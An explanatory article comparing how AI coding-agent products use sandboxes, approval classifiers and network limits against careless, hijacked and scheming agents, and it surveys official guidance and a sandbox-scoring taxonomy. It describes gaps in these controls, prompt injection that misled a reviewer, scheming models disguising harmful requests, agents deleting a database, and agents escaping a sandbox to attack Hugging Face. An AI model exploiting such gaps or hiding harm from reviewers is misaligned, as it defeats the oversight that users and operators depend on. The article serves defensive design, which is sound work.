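Cowork relies on a virtual machine instead of user approvals because few of the office workers who use it could judge a command such as `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file whose name ends in ".tmp". The user can share a folder as read-only, or let Claude write to it but not delete anything. The no-delete setting would prevent many losses from carelessness, though presumably Claude could still overwrite a file with something worse.

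Anthropic matches the strength of isolation to how well the user can oversee the agent. It considers both too much friction for experts and too much trust in everyone else to be failures. This is why Cowork has the stricter boundary, even though a developer with keys to a company's servers may have more to lose than an office worker with a folder of spreadsheets.

But people who can understand a command don't always read it before approving it. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved the dangerous command, even though they were professionals. Experienced Claude Code users also approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, although they interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting may stop an agent that drifts off course over half an hour, but not one that does its damage in seconds.

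In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on most of its plans, which moves routine decisions from the developer to the classifier. It has since announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. The company seems to rely less on its users' skill than the rule suggests. Skill would help little against a scheming model anyway, because the model would try to hide the harm from the user.

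### OpenAI's Codex

According to *Agent approvals & security* in OpenAI's Codex documentation, commands that Codex runs on a user's machine can write only in the workspace and have no network access by default. Within the workspace, the project's Git history and Codex's own settings are read-only, which guards against careless deletion of the history and stops a hijacked agent from planting a hook in the settings. Web searches return results from a cache that OpenAI maintains, which reduces exposure to hostile pages but doesn't remove it.

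The cloud version of Codex splits a job into two phases. During setup, it can use the network and any stored secrets to install packages. It then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work offline.

For the deployment repair, the local defaults would stop the agent from uploading a "diagnostics bundle", but also from deploying. The developer could approve each connection or switch on network access. If she switches it on without also enabling Codex's proxy, the agent's commands can contact any server, and a sandbox that suited a hijacked agent would then suit only a careless one.

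OpenAI's researchers are unusually explicit about which threats their automated reviewer addresses. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) tests it on synthetic cases of overeagerness and prompt injection. The reviewer refused 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the injected attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers the injection figure to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that when the reviewer allowed these additional cases, it was mostly because it judged them not serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed.

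They also warn that Auto-review does not protect against scheming. It reviews only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. A scheming model could make a harmful request look benign or do damage inside the sandbox.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the company's reviewer sees tool outputs as well as the user's messages, whereas Anthropic withholds the outputs from its classifier. OpenAI's reviewer may therefore see who owns a remote branch before letting the agent delete it. But it can also read a hostile web page, and red-teamers at OpenAI have misled it into approving commands. Designers have reason to prefer OpenAI's arrangement if they fear careless errors and Anthropic's if they fear hijacking.

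OpenAI's staff can't switch off the Codex sandbox. OpenAI (2026) describes company settings that let Codex contact expected destinations, block it from others, such as a public text-sharing site, and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators at other companies can impose similar rules. Without such rules, a user can turn off both the sandbox and the approvals with a single option.

### GitHub and Google

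GitHub puts more weight on checking an agent's work. Its Copilot cloud agent runs on a server and proposes code changes, and GitHub's documentation lists a control for each risk. The agent can push to only one branch. Automatic checks look for security flaws, vulnerable packages and exposed secrets in its code. A person has to review and merge the result, and whoever asked for the change can't approve it.

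Of the controls these vendors ship, independent review comes closest to treating the agent's output as untrusted. GitHub presents it as protection against unwanted changes and doesn't mention scheming, but a reviewer who knew the code well enough and had time to look could also catch a deliberate flaw.

Copilot's firewall addresses two threat models. GitHub justifies it by the risk that either "surprising behavior" or malicious instructions could leak code. The firewall is on by default, but an organisation's administrator can turn it on or off for every repository at once, or leave the decision to each repository (GitHub, *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026).

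A newer product, GitHub Agentic Workflows, runs agents automatically on a company's build system. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) states the broadest assumption of any product compared here: the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, use unintended channels and abuse permitted ones. Its examples are buggy and hijacked agents, but the assumption would also cover a scheming model.

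The agent in that product is given no secrets and can only propose changes to the repository, which GitHub holds until the agent has exited. Fixed checks then limit the kind and number of changes (for example, three proposed code changes per run) and remove secrets and unwanted links. Those checks could stop an agent from flooding a project with spam, but a person still has to read the code because they wouldn't detect the line that lets customers through when the permission service is slow.

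*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) cites Google's view that an agent's permissions should change with its current task and the user's current intent, rather than stay fixed. The default allowlist in Google's coding tool Antigravity fell well short of this principle.

### Where designers start

Other designers start from narrower or more pessimistic assumptions. NVIDIA's security testers take prompt injection as the starting point for their list of controls and leave the user to deal with inaccurate or manipulated output. That is a reasonable limit for advice on sandboxes, but a company that followed only this advice would have no defence against flawed code.

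NanoClaw, which connects agents to chat platforms, assumes that prompt injection will eventually succeed. Its *Security model* is based on what an agent could do once an attacker controls it completely. Each session runs in its own container, which holds no real keys. An administrator has to approve an agent's request to install a package in its own container, because an attacker would make the same request.

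NanoClaw's default settings are looser than its threat model implies. The agent's traffic is supposed to pass through a proxy, but a program can ignore the proxy and connect directly. A stricter mode blocks direct connections, but it is off by default because it breaks tools that can't use a proxy. NanoClaw also lists what a hijacked agent could still do in any mode, such as destroying its workspace, spending money through the services it is allowed to use, or writing instructions into its memory for future sessions.

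Jailoc, an open-source sandbox from the Czech internet company Seznam, has a similar gap. Seznam's *Threat Model* adopts Willison's rule about the lethal trifecta. The sandbox hides the host's credentials and blocks connections to internal networks, but it leaves the public internet open because the agent needs it. A hijacked agent could still send the project's source code to an attacker's website.

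Google DeepMind treats its internal agents as potential insider threats because, as Shah and Flynn explain, training may not have fully aligned them with the company's goals.

The table compares the products. The last column lists the main risk that remains under the default settings or that a user can reintroduce.

| Product | Threats its maker names | Main limits | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
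| claude.ai code execution | Harm to Anthropic's systems and other customers | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Access to any services the user connects |
| Claude Code | Overeager actions, mistakes, prompt injection | Operating-system sandbox; approval classifier | Users can bypass permission checks |
| Claude Cowork | Prompt injection, unsuitable approvals, possible misalignment | Virtual machine; only shared folders visible | Damage to the shared folders |
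| Codex on a user's machine | Overeager actions and prompt injection | No network; writes only in the workspace | Users can choose full access |
| Copilot cloud agent | Flawed code, leaks, prompt injection | Firewall; one branch; human review | Administrators can switch off the firewall |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Any misuse of access or channels | No secrets; checks on every proposed change | Subtle flaws in permitted changes |
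| NanoClaw | Prompt injection that succeeds | One container per session; no real keys inside | Direct internet connections |
| Jailoc | The lethal trifecta | No access to internal networks or host credentials | Uploads to public websites |

### Official guidance

Governments mostly recommend controls that help under all three threat models, without saying which model should come first. The 2026 Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and its companion report on agents sets out ten principles. Among these, least privilege addresses agents that acquire more access than a task needs, whatever their reason, and adversarial resilience addresses attacks. Runtime assurance covers both hijacking and something close to scheming, because it applies to agents whose behaviour drifts after corrupted data, manipulated context or a change in their goals.

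The companion report gives designers more help in deciding who should do what. Casper and Mindermann recommend that whoever controls the product enforce isolation. For an open-source agent that a company installs itself, this duty falls to the company and its cloud provider. Huawei Cloud, for example, warns customers that the open-source agent OpenClaw runs with the user's full permissions unless they isolate it, so an attacker who takes it over controls the whole machine.

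*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* is advice from six national cybersecurity agencies. According to Anthropic, Australia's agency led the work, and the others included CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. For its list of hazards, the Singapore companion drew on this advice, a Chinese standards report and a list of the main risks from the security organisation OWASP. The resulting list covers careless, hijacked and misaligned agents, but it doesn't give a source for each hazard. The six agencies' advice is therefore probably best read as general guidance on adopting agents, not as a design for one threat.

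NIST's work on agent identity is narrower and covers how a service can establish which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. At PocketOS, the agent used its owner's token to delete the database, so Railway's systems presumably couldn't distinguish the agent from the owner. A separate identity for the agent, with its own short-lived credentials, could have limited what it was able to delete.

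Identity also helps against hijacking, because a provider can tie a credential to one machine, which makes a stolen copy useless elsewhere. It does less against a scheming model, which would act under its own valid identity, though investigators could trace the harm to that identity. NIST's interest extends beyond identity, since its January request for information covered a wider range of threats.

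None of this guidance yet makes least privilege an enforceable rule for agents. Casper and Mindermann describe their findings as exploratory and treat similar practices at several companies as a sign of convergence. Agreement among companies is useful evidence of what they consider practical, but weaker evidence that the practices work, because the companies may share the same blind spots.

### What users do

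Users often run agents with fewer checks than the vendor intended. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, before auto mode became the default, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Among active command-line users, 49.5% had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% had either bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

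Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a dangerously broad one if the figures cover all active users, and about half did if they cover only rule-writers.

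Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". In Codex, such a rule removes the approval prompt and also lets the command run outside the sandbox. One user had permanently approved a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no restrictions.

These figures don't show how many users are reckless. Bypassing the checks inside a well-configured container may be safer than approving prompts on a laptop, and Anthropic offers a container set-up for that purpose. The 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once, perhaps for a harmless test command. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of it.

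Anthropic also had a reason to publish the figures, because they support its decision to make auto mode the default. Independent numbers are scarce. Prasakis's small survey included many security workers, so it may well overstate how many ordinary developers use a sandbox.

Some employers have taken the decision away from individual developers. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks. Since mid-May, the classifier has refused at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Another customer, Garner Health, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. These are success stories from a vendor, but they suggest that a company can improve on its employees' habits by setting a default they are willing to keep.

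### What explains the choices

How much isolation an agent needs depends partly on how far its designer trusts its inputs. Copilot's cloud agent takes tasks only from people who can already change the repository, and it never receives comments from anyone else. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a finer-grained filter, which decides whether an agent may read a text based on the author's relationship to the project and any vetting the text has had. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, prefers this to scanning for hostile wording because attackers learn to rephrase. But the filter also blocks useful reports written by strangers, and it doesn't help if a trusted colleague passes on an attacker's text.

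Practitioners often give an agent more freedom when its actions can be undone. Codex recommends letting the agent edit a folder that is under version control, but only read one that isn't. UT Austin's teaching slides propose a similar rule, under which sandboxed, reversible work runs freely and outward-facing, irreversible actions always need approval. Version control can't undo a leak, so Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

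The value of what the agent can reach matters too. NanoClaw advises users to turn on its stricter network mode when an agent talks to untrusted people or holds credentials worth stealing. The advice is sound, but it depends on users knowing which credentials the agent holds and what they allow, and Crane didn't know that his token could delete a database.

An exercise in the Texas slides shows how these factors combine. An agent reviews a stranger's code in a repository that also contains the product's deployment key, and it would run the stranger's tests and fetch documentation. Reviewing code is routine and easy to undo, but the tests are a stranger's code and the key may give access to production. The designer should remove the key and limit the network before the tests run, even if she would accept looser settings for her own code.

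An agent's capability can determine whether a company releases it at all. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage for a general release. It expects to release similarly capable models more widely once safeguards improve and other organisations have strengthened their critical systems.

Much of the remaining difference probably depends on who bears the loss. On claude.ai, a failure could damage Anthropic's own systems, and users can't choose weaker isolation. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* similarly tells developers who build services on its models to use isolated machines and to separate users who must not share data. The owner of a personal laptop bears most of the loss herself, and both companies let her switch the protections off, although OpenAI doesn't allow its own employees to do so.

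Another reason for this pattern is that a company knows its own employees' work better than its customers', so it can write strict rules for them without blocking much that they need. Cowork is an exception, since it has strict isolation even though the user would bear most of the loss. The user's limited ability to supervise the agent seems to have mattered more. Neither factor protects outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no say in OpenAI's sandbox.

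### Scoring sandboxes

Vendors use the word "sandbox" for very different protections, so some people have proposed scores to compare them. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes one such scheme, the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy. The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers, including files, network, credentials and logs, and rates the strength of each from 0 to 4.

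| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | A shell with the user's full access |
| 1 | The agent's programs can ignore the limit | An optional proxy setting |
| 2 | Software enforces the limit, but an operator can change it | A network proxy the agent has to use |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and nothing can undo it once it applies | Kernel rules that restrict a program's files |
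| 4 | The protected thing isn't in the sandbox | A key that a proxy adds from outside |

The scale can show a gap between what a vendor assumes and what it ships. NanoClaw would probably earn 4 for credentials, because no real key enters the container, but about 1 for the network at its default settings, because a program can ignore the proxy. Under the taxonomy, data theft counts as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2, so NanoClaw would fail that test until the user turned on the stricter mode.

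A passing score doesn't prove that a sandbox is safe, because even a strong barrier can have the wrong destination on its permitted list. Claude Cowork would probably have passed the same check when an attacker could obtain a user's files through Anthropic's own address, which was on the list.

The taxonomy also advises companies to combine products and count the highest score at each layer. That can mislead if the products cover different actions. A high score for the file limits in Claude Code's operating-system sandbox, for example, wouldn't apply to the agent's built-in file tools.

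Coder's chief executive tried to score the environment from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but found that OpenAI had published too little to score several layers. He gave the network a 2 and credentials a 0 or 1. The credential score is questionable because he based it on the keys that let the agents move through Hugging Face's systems. Those keys are evidence of how Hugging Face stored its secrets, but they show little about OpenAI's sandbox. His stronger point is that the taxonomy has no score for how quickly people learn of a failure or stop an escaped agent.

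People who promote such scores can also benefit from them. Coder sells software for running development environments, including those that coding agents use, and gains if companies decide their present sandboxes are inadequate. The security firm Adversa AI publishes its own ratings of agents, and its *GitHub Copilot Agent Security Risks* gives Copilot 5.32 overall, with separate scores for attack surface, blast radius and defences. A worrying score may bring a security firm customers. A designer also can't tell from a single total which control to change.

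Most of the taxonomy's scores for its 26 products come from documentation, not tests, but it includes a program that anyone can run inside a sandbox to check the claims. A buyer should give more weight to that program's result on her own configuration than to a published score, since one user setting can remove the protection the score was based on.
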